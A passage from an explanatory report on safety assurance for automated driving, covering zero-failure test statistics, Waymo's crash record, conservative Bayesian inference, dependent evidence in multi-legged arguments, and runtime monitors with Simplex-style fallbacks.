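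One possible explanation is that the simulated radar and laser sometimes exceed their limits in scenes where the contracts assume they do not, though the runs may also have differed in some other way. In either case, most of the improvement from 91.55% to 94.59% comes from the higher success rate, and only about half a percentage point comes from the larger effective sample. This does not affect the tool's logic, because its result is guaranteed to be sound only if the assumptions are true.

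The assumptions about traffic matter just as much. The contract for the whole car assumes that the car in front never decelerates faster than the braking car can, and that the gap between them changes only because of their relative speed. A lorry ahead that hits a wall and stops dead violates the first assumption, and a car that cuts in violates the second. In both cases the contract counts as satisfied even if there is a collision. Vin and colleagues list these assumptions in the generated case, and an engineer would have to compare them with what happens on real roads.

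The case study does not contain a learned model. Its "camera" is the true distance plus a small random error, so no network processes an image. Vin and colleagues leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work. They describe the example as simplified and use it to show that the method of combination works.

A second case study, of a drone that flies along a wall in wind, gives cleaner evidence of the benefit. Ordinary testing covered 1,752 flights without a failure and gave a bound of 99.61%. The combined analysis simulated 1,738 flights, also without a failure, counted another 1,980 as successes because they met the conditions of the proof, and reached a bound of 99.81%. Vin and colleagues spent a long time writing the proofs for the braking system by hand, but an AI coding assistant wrote those for the drone in a few minutes. This is a fairly safe use of such an assistant because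 Lean rejects an invalid proof whoever wrote it, although it does not check whether the contract is the one the engineers needed.

For the pedestrian example, a bound of 94.59% would be far too low. The car may fail in at most 1% of critical encounters, and the assumption about the brakes alone would use up that allowance.

### When there is no detector to test

Some newer driving systems have no separate detector. A single "end-to-end" model turns camera images into a planned path and speed, as SimLingo does, or directly into steering and braking commands. Its internal values may represent a pedestrian at 25 metres, but the model does not have to report this, so a packet such as PD-017 has no claim to support. Engineers cannot draw up a confusion matrix without reported states, and they have no boundary inside the model at which to write a contract.

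Training a model to drive end to end removes the perception interface but moves the semantic gap to the behaviour of the whole car, for which a complete specification is at least as hard to write. The designers could argue that detection accuracy was never the goal, and that they no longer have to choose between a limit on per-frame errors and a limit on failed encounters, or decide in advance which objects matter. This argument has some merit, because per-frame error rates predict failed encounters poorly.

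The main evidence left is the behaviour of the whole car in simulation and on the road. It is directly relevant to the top claim, and a team with a conventional detector needs it too, but it is expensive to collect, especially for rare failures. Vin and colleagues point out that a team with separate components can keep its evidence for those that did not change. This does not help a team with an end-to-end model, which has no separate components.

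Developers can also train the model to report pedestrians as an extra output. They could then repeat the test behind PD-017, but the result would support a claim about braking only if the braking depends on the report. The model might report a pedestrian and fail to brake, or brake for one it never reported. The spoken explanations of a model like SimLingo have the same weakness.

### Putting the interfaces back

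Zheng and colleagues propose restoring the missing boundaries in systems that use foundation models. In their Foundation Model Assurance Stack, a large model may interpret the scene and suggest plans but does not control the vehicle directly. It fills in a "symbolic world model", an explicit record of objects, positions and relations, which other software uses to make decisions.

Zheng and colleagues want the interface to define the vocabulary, units and coordinates of the large model's reports, how long each report remains valid, how uncertain it is, where it came from, and how to handle ambiguous observations. For the braking car, "pedestrian, 25 metres" is therefore not enough. A fuller report might describe an object that is probably a pedestrian, is between 24 and 27 metres away and was last seen a tenth of a second ago, and note that the estimate is reliable only in daylight. A contract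 can then state how often the true distance must lie within the reported range.

With such reports, engineers could again weight errors by how often each kind of scene occurs, build a confusion matrix from true and reported objects, and combine contracts. Zheng and colleagues also suggest proving only properties that can be stated precisely, such as those of the interfaces and planning rules, rather than trying to prove a huge model correct. Researchers have already verified small neural controllers, including one for emergency braking, together with a model of the vehicle.

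The record of objects would also give testers a better basis for measuring coverage than pixels or neurons. They could check whether they have tried every relevant combination of pedestrian, parked vehicle and road layout. Zheng and colleagues cite two tools that generate test scenarios, TARGET from traffic regulations and SAFE from accident reports. In both, a foundation model reads the text and produces a structured description, from which the tool builds the executable scenario. If a test reveals a collision, engineers can look up which object was missing from the record or which assumption had failed.

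Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that this structure has drawbacks. Information can be lost at each boundary, the symbols never cover everything in an open world, and perception errors end up in the record. For example, an end-to-end model might slow down for a child inside a large cardboard costume without ever classifying the odd shape. If the record allows only "pedestrian", "vehicle" and "fixed object", the system has to choose one, and labelling the child a "fixed object" beside the road gives it a reason to keep driving.

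They propose that a component report "unknown" when it cannot tell what an object is. The controller then needs a way to handle unknown objects. If it brakes hard for all of them, drivers behind may run into the car, and if it ignores them, it repeats SMIRK's mistake with the construction worker. The designers therefore need a separate requirement for unknown objects, with its own tolerable rate and tests.

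Experiments are needed to determine how much the interfaces reduce driving performance. A car with explicit interfaces could be easier to make a safety argument for and still hit more people than an end-to-end car, if the information lost at the interfaces would have made it brake. Its designers would need to compare the two cars in the same critical encounters before presenting the easier argument as a gain in safety.

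## Rare failures and the combination of evidence

The braking car must not fail to brake in time more than once per million hours of driving. To test that figure directly, engineers have to drive the car and wait for failures, which will take a very long time if the car is good. They can use simple statistics to work out how much they can conclude from a long run without failures.

### What a run without failures establishes

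Suppose the car fails in each trial with probability p, independently of the other trials. It then gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which such a run would have had a probability of only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

This rule approximates Tan's exact figure of 299 trials for a limit of 1%. It also applies to hours of operation. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of none in t hours is e^(−λt), which falls to 5% when t ≈ 3/λ. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁶ failures per hour therefore takes about 3 million hours without a failure. A hundred cars driving ten hours a day would need more than eight years to accumulate those hours.

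If one failure occurs, the engineers need 4.7 million hours in total to support the same limit, and after two they need 6.3 million. A car that only just meets the target has a 5% chance of passing by driving 3 million hours without a failure. Even a car with a tenth of the permitted failure rate has only a 74% chance.

Testing staged encounters is much faster than accumulating driving hours. The car has one critical encounter per 10,000 hours, so 3 million hours contain only about 300 of them. If the engineers stage 300 encounters on a test track and the car brakes in time in every one, they reach the same upper limit on failures, 1% of encounters, within weeks. But they have to show that the staged encounters resemble the real ones and come in the same proportions, and that they know how often real ones occur.

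The trials must also be independent, which 300 runs past the same dummy on one sunny afternoon would not be. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines cases where independence is in doubt and finds that more testing is needed after several failures in a row than after the same number spread out.

Finally, *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires the test hours to come from the software version that the reliability claim is about. If the carmaker releases new software every three months, it would need more than 3,300 cars driving ten hours a day to complete 3 million hours before the next release resets the count. The carmaker can try to carry over some of the old hours, but must then argue that the change did not make the car worse.

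### From 275 million miles to today's fleets

Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this rule to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American traffic at the time caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. Driverless cars would have to travel that far without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are no deadlier. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years. To estimate the rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles.

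*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that the 95% here means a fleet with a death rate above the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of such a clean record. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below the limit.

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has now driven almost that far. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American urban areas up to the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same places. The counts in the top three rows below are calculated from its published differences and percentages.

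| Type of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo's cars | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | about 1,020 | about 180 | 82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% |

Luck cannot explain these differences. Given three serious crashes, the 95% upper confidence limit on the long-run average is 7.8 over the same distance, which is 13% of the human figure. If we assume the cars averaged 15 miles an hour, they drove for about 18 million hours. This supports an upper limit below 10⁻⁶ serious crashes per hour for the fleet as a whole.

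An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), had similar results. Researchers examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The reduction in all crashes was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than the human rate. The researchers counted only the crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which were 22% of the 736 in their data. They could not calculate rates for other companies, which do not publish their driverless mileage.

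The record establishes much less about deaths, and Waymo states that it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. At the national rate Kalra and Paddock used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, about three deaths would be expected in 271.3 million miles. Waymo's cars have been involved in at least one fatal crash. *Data* (2026), a newspaper report on the company's record in Phoenix, describes a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell, and died after another car hit him. With one death, the 95% upper limit on Waymo's rate is about 1.75 per 100 million miles, which is above the national rate. Even with no deaths, the limit would have been 1.10. The national rate is also a rough standard, because it includes freeways and rural roads.

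The figures also combine many software releases. Waymo explains that dividing the miles by release would leave too little data for each, and that it uses its safety case, not the crash comparison, to decide whether a release is safe enough. This is reasonable, but a new release could be worse in some rare situation without visibly changing the totals.

For example, the comparison's totals exclude freeways. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that California barred Waymo from its freeways in November 2026 after the company's cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) describes a recall filing with eleven closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision. A crash count would have missed all eleven even if it had covered freeways, although a car among road workers is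 in a hazardous state whether or not it hits anyone.

Critics also object that the human benchmark includes old cars and distracted drivers, and that the comparison therefore mostly shows how well automatic emergency braking works (Infobae, *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes*, 2026). The age of the cars seems to explain little of the difference. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, done with the insurer Swiss Re, in which its cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than all human-driven cars and 90% fewer than recent models. But the benchmark still includes distracted drivers, and an attentive driver would be harder to beat.

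### Starting from a prior belief

A carmaker with a new model has no such fleet, but it has other reasons to expect the car to brake, such as component tests and proofs about the controller. Bayesian inference can take these into account. It describes uncertainty about the failure rate with a probability distribution (the prior) and updates the distribution as test results arrive.

Nobody can justify a complete prior. An engineer may be able to defend a statement such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is below 10⁻³", an example from *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), but infinitely many priors are consistent with it. Conservative Bayesian inference uses the lowest confidence that any of these priors would give after the tests.

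For the braking car, suppose an assessor has read PD-017, the proof about the controller and the brake records. The assessor is 90% confident that the car fails in at most 0.5% of critical encounters and has no opinion about how the probability is spread on either side of that value. The claim is that the car fails in at most 1% of them, and the assessor wants to be 95% confident in it.

The least favourable prior places 90% of the probability at exactly 0.5% and the remaining 10% just above 1%. These are the two failure rates, among those the belief allows, that a run without failures does least to tell apart. After n encounters without a failure, a formula from Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, gives a confidence of at least

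0.9 × 0.995ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.995ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.99ⁿ).

Before the tests, the odds in favour of the claim are 9 to 1. Each success multiplies them by 0.995/0.99, or about 1.005. A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, which takes 149 encounters. Other beliefs give other numbers:

| Prior confidence | Failure rate it concerns | Failure-free encounters for 95% confidence in "at most 1%" |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | at most 0.1% | 83 |
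| 90% | at most 0.5% | 149 |
| 90% | at most 0.9% | 741 |
| 80% | at most 0.5% | 310 |
| 50% | at most 0.5% | 585 |

The lower rows require more than the 299 encounters of the simple rule because their result is stronger: a probability that the claim is true. The table also shows that the assessor's prior belief must be in a lower failure rate than the claim requires. If the assessor is 90% confident only that the failure rate is at most 1%, the least favourable prior places all its probability at 1% or just above it, and no number of successes changes the odds that the claim is true.

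If the car fails in the 150th encounter, the guaranteed confidence falls from 95% to 28%, and it takes another 389 successes to recover. These figures assume that the assessor can rule out failure rates below 1 in 10,000. Without such a floor, the least favourable prior places the 90% probability on a practically perfect car. One failure refutes that hypothesis and permanently reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero.

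Salako and Muhammad found that the level of detail in the records also affects how confident an assessor can be after a failure. They consider a monitor that watches a self-driving car and intervenes when it classifies a planned movement as dangerous. The monitor fails once after a long run of successes. If the log shows only that it failed, a finite number of further successes restores the assessor's confidence. If the log also shows whether the failure was a false alarm or a missed danger, the guaranteed confidence falls to zero and stays there, unless the assessor can justify a minimum rate for each type of failure. This is because the assessor could have believed that one type almost never happens, and the logged failure may be of that type. Salako and Muhammad warn that the higher confidence obtained from the less detailed log can be dangerously optimistic.

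The method makes its required inputs explicit, but the 90% is still a judgement. Salako and Muhammad suggest formal interviews in which experts consider the development process, test results and comparable systems. They also advise repeating the calculation with other defensible values. The assessor must also avoid counting evidence twice. If PD-017 helped to justify the 90%, its 4,000 encounters cannot also serve as trials.

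In the worked case, the 149 encounters raise the assessor's confidence from 90% to 95%. The initial 90% came from other evidence. Safety cases for rare failures have to combine different kinds of evidence because no practical amount of testing would provide enough confidence alone. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* adds that simulation and physical tests have different weaknesses: simulation can cover many scenarios but depends on the fidelity of its models, while physical tests need no model but cover few scenarios for a short time.

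### Why more packets may add little

Suppose the safety case has two lines of argument for the claim that the car brakes in time. One combines tests of the camera model on simulated images with contracts for the controller and brakes. The other runs the complete car through simulated encounters. Each has a 5% chance of being unsound, meaning that some premise is false. (The figures are invented, and an unsound argument can still have a true conclusion.)

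If the two are independent, both are unsound with probability 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. But both use the same simulator. Suppose that 4 of the 5 percentage points come from one possible fault in it, such as missing glare. With probability 4%, the fault exists and ruins both arguments. Otherwise, each has about a 1% chance of failing for its own reasons. The probability that both are unsound is then

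0.04 + 0.96 × 0.0104² ≈ 0.0401,

sixteen times the figure for independent arguments. The engineers can try to improve on this in several ways:

| Evidence | Probability that every line of argument is unsound |
|---|---|
| Two independent lines | 0.25% |
| Two lines that share the simulator | 4.01% |
| Three lines that share the simulator | 4.00% |
| Two lines that share the simulator, after checks reduce the chance of the shared fault to 1% | 1.01% |
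| Two lines that share the simulator and an independent one based on track tests, also with a 5% chance of being unsound | 0.20% |

A third evidence packet from the same simulator adds almost no support to the safety argument here, however many scenes it covers. Checking the simulator or gathering evidence without it helps far more.

Simulators are a common source of such shared faults because engineers use them at so many points. In the braking example, they may have used the same simulator to validate the required miss rate, test the camera model, tune the controller and test the complete car. If the simulated road has too much grip, the requirement is too lenient and the system test is too easy, so the two results agree despite the error.

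Engineers make a simulator credible by comparing it with physical tests for the quantity they want to use, under the conditions in the claim. A simulator that predicts braking distance to within 2% may still be useless for simulating glare. The comparison should use runs that nobody used to tune the simulator, because tuning partly causes the match. A second simulator helps only against faults the two do not share, and both may well use the same friction tables or pedestrian figures. If two simulators disagree, as some of SMIRK's developers found, at least one is wrong, but agreement is weaker evidence that both are right.

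Hardware can have the same problem. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that redundant components may share software, communication links, calibration or a power supply. Sources of evidence can also share test labels. Huang calls such sources "one witness rather than two" and shows how to look for the problem. In 456 recorded runs of language-model agents, a benchmark's scoring and a separate monitor both flagged the same 161 runs as failures. Two independent methods that each flagged as many runs as these did would have agreed on about 93. Huang attributes the excess to shared labels and does not treat it as confirmation. The carmaker could make a similar comparison by checking which encounters two of its test methods both report as safe, and whether the methods rely on the same distance measurements.

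### Two-legged arguments

Safety engineers call a case with two separate lines of support a two-legged argument. The idea resembles redundancy in a machine, where a second channel takes over when the first fails. *Multi-Legged Arguments* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2003) applies the theory of redundant software to such arguments. According to that theory, two versions of a program can fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, because different programmers find the same problems hard. The doubts about two legs can be dependent in the same way, so an author cannot simply multiply them to get the doubt about the whole case.

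Littlewood and Wright (2007) worked out an idealised example in *The Use of Multilegged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims for Software-Based Systems*, with statistical testing as one leg and formal verification as the other. In one reasonably plausible setting, adding the second leg reduced the remaining doubt by a factor of three, a useful gain but far smaller than the factor of twenty that independence would give in the example above.

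They also found, more surprisingly, that a second leg that comes out entirely in favour of the system can lower confidence in the claim. They leave open how often this would happen with real experts and systems, but an invented example involving the braking car shows how it can happen.

An engineer is 80% confident that the car is safe. There is an independent 5% chance that the simulator has a fault that makes it report every test as a pass. In a working simulator, a safe car passes Test A, which is moderately hard, 90% of the time, and an unsafe car passes it 10% of the time. Test B is much harder. In a working simulator, a safe car passes it only 10% of the time and an unsafe car never passes it.

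| Results | Confidence that the car is safe | Probability that the simulator is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 80% | 5% |
| Passes A | 96% | 7% |
| Passes B | 92% | 40% |
| Passes A and B | 92% | 42% |

Each result alone raises the engineer's confidence. But after the car has passed test A, passing test B lowers that confidence from 96% to 92%, because passing both is so improbable that a faulty simulator becomes a good explanation. If the simulator is faulty, neither result is evidence about the car, and the engineer's confidence returns to 80%.

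Many test managers would recognise an informal version of this situation, in which results look too good and somebody asks whether the test was switched on. In the example, the right response to passing test B is to inspect the simulator, for instance by using it to test a car with its camera covered.

### Confidence as a number

The calculation for tests A and B is a small Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain quantities with arrows from causes to effects. Here the quantities are the car's safety, the simulator's condition and the two test results. Each quantity has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its causes' values. When a result arrives, software uses the tables to update the probabilities of the other quantities. A large network can cover an entire assurance case. The main advantage of a Bayesian network is that it represents a shared fault as a single quantity,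 so the calculation does not count the fault as two separate doubts.

The disadvantage is that somebody has to fill in the tables. If the chance of a faulty simulator in the example is 1% instead of 5%, passing test B after test A raises confidence slightly, from 97.1% to 97.5%. Whether passing test B raises or lowers confidence therefore depends on the chance of a faulty simulator, which nobody has measured.

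Belief functions, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed, let an assessor divide a total weight of 1 among "true", "false" and "don't know". A packet from a small test might give a claim 0.8 for "true" and 0.2 for "don't know". The claim then has a belief of 0.8 and a plausibility of 1, since no evidence counts against it. An ordinary probability of 0.8 would give the remaining 0.2 to "false", even though the test produced no evidence that the claim is false.

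Dempster's rule combines two packets by multiplying their weights. If each packet gives 0.8 to belief and 0.2 to "don't know", the combined weight for "don't know" is 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04, and the belief rises to 0.96. The rule assumes that the packets are independent, so if an engineer enters the same packet twice under different names, the belief also rises to 0.96.

Strong conflict between sources causes another problem, as Lotfi Zadeh showed with an example of two doctors. One is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and gives a brain tumour a 1% chance. The other is 99% sure of concussion and also gives a tumour a 1% chance. Dempster's rule discards the contradictory combinations, which leaves a tumour as certain even though both doctors considered it very unlikely. Later researchers proposed other rules for such conflicts, so an assessor has to choose among them.

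Barrett and colleagues tried two simpler methods from Assurance 2.0 on a seven-part fragment of a safety case, in which every part had to hold. The sum-of-doubts method adds up the doubts about the parts, and the product method multiplies the confidences. Both methods required 99.3% confidence in each part to reach 95% confidence in the whole fragment. They doubt that anyone could justify such high confidence in judgements about uncertain future events, and a complete safety case has many more than seven parts.

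The two methods agree closely because their results differ only by products of small doubts. The sum assumes that no two doubts overlap, which is the worst case, and the product assumes that the parts are independent. If one possible fault accounted for the entire 0.7% doubt about each of the seven parts, the doubt about the whole would be only 0.7%, not about 5%. When every part has to hold, ignoring a shared fault therefore makes the result too cautious, so an assessor can be relaxed about independence. When the author claims that any one of several arguments is enough, as with the two legs, ignoring a shared fault makes the result far too optimistic, so the assessor should be very strict about independence.

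A rough estimate can show where further work is worthwhile. Suppose the safety case concludes that the car fails at most 10⁻⁶ times per hour, but there is a 5% chance that the argument is unsound, in which case the rate could be 10⁻⁴. The expected rate is then up to

0.95 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.05 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁶,

and five-sixths of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. More tests that halve the 10⁻⁶ would barely change the total, whereas halving the doubt about the argument would cut it by about 40%.

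### The case against the numbers

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2017) examines twelve proposals for calculating confidence in assurance arguments, most of which use Bayesian networks or belief functions. Graydon and Holloway made small changes to the examples that the proposals' own developers had published and found that every technique could produce implausible results. They also noted that the developers had rarely tested their techniques in experiments or against historical cases, and had usually offered only an illustrative example with a sensible-looking answer. They concluded that the techniques need more validation before anyone uses them to help decide whether to field a critical system.

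Averaging shows how such a result can arise. Suppose a claim about the car depends on ten subclaims, and software averages the confidence in them. Nine have 99% confidence, and the tenth, that the simulator represents low sun, has 10%. The average is 90%, which looks high, but multiplying the ten values gives about 9%.

Graydon and Holloway criticise turning judgements about every part of an argument into a single figure for the whole. Their criticism applies less to the zero-failure bound and conservative Bayesian inference. Both concern a measurable failure rate, and statisticians can prove what follows from each method's assumptions.

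Bloomfield and Rushby defend a limited use of that step. They estimate probabilities only once a case meets their standard of indefeasibility, which means that no credible doubt remains that would overturn it, and they use deliberately simple and conservative methods. In the averaging example, the case would not meet that standard because of the doubt about low sun, so no one would estimate a probability. This approach prevents the worst results, but the remaining estimates are still judgements without a track record.

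Barrett and colleagues make a more modest defence. They found credible figures very hard to obtain, but they think trying to obtain them improves a safety case because it forces people to ask which doubts matter most. They also used several language models as an expert panel, which gives estimates that others can reproduce. Reproducible estimates can still be wrong, and language models trained on similar texts are another example of sources that may not be independent.

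The main alternative is to list the unresolved doubts in words. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly, Knight and Graydon, 2011) proposed this, calling the doubts "assurance deficits" and requiring a justification for any left open. An entry for the braking car might read: "The simulator, on which both arguments for braking depend, does not render glare. If the camera model misses many more pedestrians in low sun, the car exceeds its target. Track tests in low sun are due in October. Until then, the car may not drive within two hours of sunrise or sunset."

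A safety manager can act on this entry, and an engineer can show that it is wrong, but neither can do much with a confidence of 93%. However, a list of doubts has no total, and forty minor doubts, each reasonably accepted, may together be worse than one serious doubt that would have stopped the release. Adding up rough estimates is a fair check against this, as long as the sum is used only to delay a release and never to justify one.

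## Checking assumptions during operation

PD-017, the packet that records the pedestrian test, assumes a clean windscreen. A muddy lorry in front can dirty the windscreen within a minute, and the measured miss rate of 0.30% then no longer applies, even though the test was sound and the record is intact. Every packet has this weakness, because analysts work with recordings, simulators or equations rather than with the car on the road.

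Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, express the relation as a formula. Let m be a model of the system, x the data used to design it, w the real system and e its surroundings. Then

(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (w, e, m, x ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G).

If the model and data satisfy the abstract guarantee Ĝ, and the assumption A holds, then the real system satisfies the real-world guarantee G. If A fails, G may still be true, but the analysis no longer supports it.

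### A survey of assumptions

Li and his co-authors collected 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on the control, verification and runtime assurance of cyber-physical systems. They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees and sorted the assumptions into 14 types in four categories. One assumption can belong to several types, so the shares below are out of the 637 type labels assigned.

| Category | What the assumptions concern | Share |
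|---|---|---|
| Modelling | How the analysis simplifies the system, how accurate that is, and properties of neural networks | 53.8% |
| External constraints | Surroundings, human behaviour, faults, and tools such as simulators | 19.0% |
| Physical | Physics, limits of brakes and motors, starting state, timing | 18.7% |
| Interface and estimation | Sensors and perception | 8.5% |

The two types that concern neural networks make up only about 4% of the labels. Safety is the most common guarantee, but perception assumptions support it less often than they support guarantees of feasibility or performance. Many safety guarantees hold only if the system starts in certain states. For example, a proof that a car can stop for a pedestrian 25 metres away does not cover a pedestrian who appears 10 metres away.

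One paper in the survey states its sensing assumption precisely: in every window of m measurements, at most k are missing. An engineer can program a counter to check this during operation, but not to check an assumption as vague as "the sensors work".

The survey covers published papers, so carmakers may well record more assumptions than academics have room to print. Li and colleagues warn that they may have counted some assumptions about sensing and neural networks under their broad label for simplified models. A team that builds an evidence packet around a published proof should still expect to write the perception assumptions itself.

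### What a monitor can check

A runtime monitor checks during operation whether a property or assumption still holds. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, distinguish three types, which they apply to a system that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. In the braking car they would work as follows:

- An operational design domain monitor uses a rain sensor, a clock and the speedometer to check that the car is on a dry road, in daylight and below 50 km/h.
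- An out-of-distribution monitor checks whether an image resembles the training data, as SMIRK's second model did.
- An out-of-model-scope monitor looks for signs that this particular model is failing, such as a pedestrian who disappears from one frame and returns in the next.

The second type is at best a rough proxy for errors, because a model can handle an unfamiliar image correctly and fail on a familiar one. For example, SMIRK's monitor rejected a construction worker whom the detector had found.

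*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes three measures of a monitor: the safety it adds, the hazard that remains and the loss of availability. Suppose a car's camera model fails in 10 of 1,000 encounters. A monitor catches 6 of these failures but also rejects 50 encounters that the model would have handled. It removes 60% of the failures, leaves 4 and loses about 5% of the good encounters. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the car does after a rejection.

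### A monitor with a simple fallback

Many designers hope to avoid the question of how good the learned component is. They use the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha pioneered for control systems. As *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes it, a high-performance controller without safety guarantees normally runs the system, and a monitor decides when to switch to a simple, safe controller. The argument has four premises:

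1. The monitor detects every dangerous situation in time.
2. Switching to the fallback is safe.
3. The fallback is safe from the state in which it takes over.
4. The monitor and the learned component do not fail together.

If all four are true, the system is safe with respect to the hazard that the monitor checks, however badly the learned component performs. According to *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020), developers who establish sufficient independence under IEC 61508 can treat the learned component as not safety-related and assign its integrity level to the monitor instead.

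**Detection in time.** If the monitor is a trained model, its miss rate is as hard to establish as the detector's. The best solution is a monitor simple enough to analyse. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) uses a conventional lidar algorithm that is certain to detect an obstacle at distance x if its height y satisfies y ≥ kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. If k were 0.02 and b were 0.3 metres (invented values), the algorithm would be certain to detect a child one metre tall at up to 35 metres, but the formula would not guarantee detection, at any distance, of a person lying on the road who rises only 25 centimetres above it.

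This reply works only for a narrower claim. Bansal and his co-authors assume that obstacles stand still, and they note that the guarantee also holds for obstacles moving away. It does not cover a pedestrian who walks into the road. The car needs about 2.2 seconds to brake to a stop from 50 km/h, and someone walking at 2 metres a second covers about 4.5 metres in that time. A monitor that allowed for this would have to brake for anyone within 4.5 metres of the car's path, which includes most people on a city pavement. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* lists such "overzealous guards" as a defeater because they can make the wider system unsafe.

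Switching from a learned planner to a fallback controller can itself create a hazard. If the monitor brakes fully after the planner has started to steer around a parked van, the car may stop halfway into the oncoming lane. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) adds that a learned function on fast hardware can get out of step with the monitor's expected timing. Designers can address these problems by specifying the handover as carefully as the two controllers, testing it from every manoeuvre, and keeping the fallback in control until the car has stopped.

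Bansal and colleagues also propose a version in which the monitor reports which constraint the plan violates and requests another plan, and the fallback takes over only if that one fails too. They prove that the chosen action is always safe, because it has either passed a sound check or come from the fallback. But the proof assumes that the car's state stays fixed during this exchange. At 50 km/h, if the planner takes 0.2 seconds to respond, the car has 2.8 metres less in which to brake.

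**The state at handover.** A fallback can recover only from some states, and the monitor must switch before the system leaves them. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, point out that the size of the region engineers can certify limits how much freedom the untrusted controller gets. Their method for mobile robots calculates the region from the current context and switches between several fallback controllers. The states a car can recover from also depend on context. Braking from 50 km/h takes 12 metres at 8 metres per second squared, but 24 metres on a wet road that allows only half that deceleration.

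A more awkward objection is that stopping may itself be unsafe. In *Perception Simplex* (2022), the design that Bansal and colleagues build on, the safety layer abandons the trip and brings the car to a full stop. A car stopped in a live traffic lane is a hazard to the drivers behind it. Suppose a driverless car makes one unnecessary stop per 1,000 hours. If one in 10,000 of these stops leads to a serious collision on slow city streets, the monitor causes 10⁻⁷ serious collisions per hour. If one in 100 does so on a motorway, the monitor causes 10⁻⁵ per hour, ten times the rate at which the braking car may fail to brake.

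A better fallback would pull over, but it would then need to find the side of the road and check that it is clear, so it would no longer be simple. The best available answer is to restrict the car to roads where a stop is tolerable, and to support that with a separate claim about how often the car will stop and how often someone will hit it.

A lidar and a camera behind the same dirty windscreen can fail at the same time. *Safety Enhancement of AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicle Architectures via Assurance Case Design Analysis* (Faron, 2026) describes a redesign of a student competition car that adds a safety layer made up only of deterministic algorithms, but this layer uses the same sensor data as the learned layer. Using different algorithms protects against processing errors but not against bad data. Bansal and colleagues assume that no sensor fails and leave sensor faults to other methods.

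They do analyse another way the monitor and the obstacle detector can fail together. If both use the output of the same learned function, such as one that cleans up the images, a fault in that function can corrupt both. They prove that this breaks the guarantee, and prohibit it. They allow the monitor to use learned lane detection, because neither lane detection nor obstacle detection depends on the other's output. The monitor brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane but only releases the throttle for those in the next lane, which reduces unnecessary stops.

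The two functions are not fully independent, because both use the same images and, in the main experiment, both are outputs of one end-to-end network. Low sun could hide a child from the obstacle detector and also shift the detected lane boundary, so that the monitor places the child in the next lane. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that their design carries more risk than its predecessor when both functions fail, but note that neither design gives a guarantee in that case. A carmaker would still need to know how often both fail together. It could give the monitor its own sensor and power supply, then count joint failures in recorded drives.

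The argument is therefore useful for a well-defined hazard such as hitting a stationary object, but much less useful for one such as a child running into the road. For the well-defined hazard, it replaces a claim about millions of weights with claims about geometry, timing and wiring, which engineers know how to check.

### Safety cases that change with the data

Zheng and colleagues argue that certification based only on an assessment before release is poorly suited to these systems, because models, surroundings and data all change. The usual answer is a dynamic assurance case, which uses operating data to update confidence in particular claims. Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli presented the idea in 2015. In some later versions, surveyed in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025), software modifies the argument when it detects a hazard.

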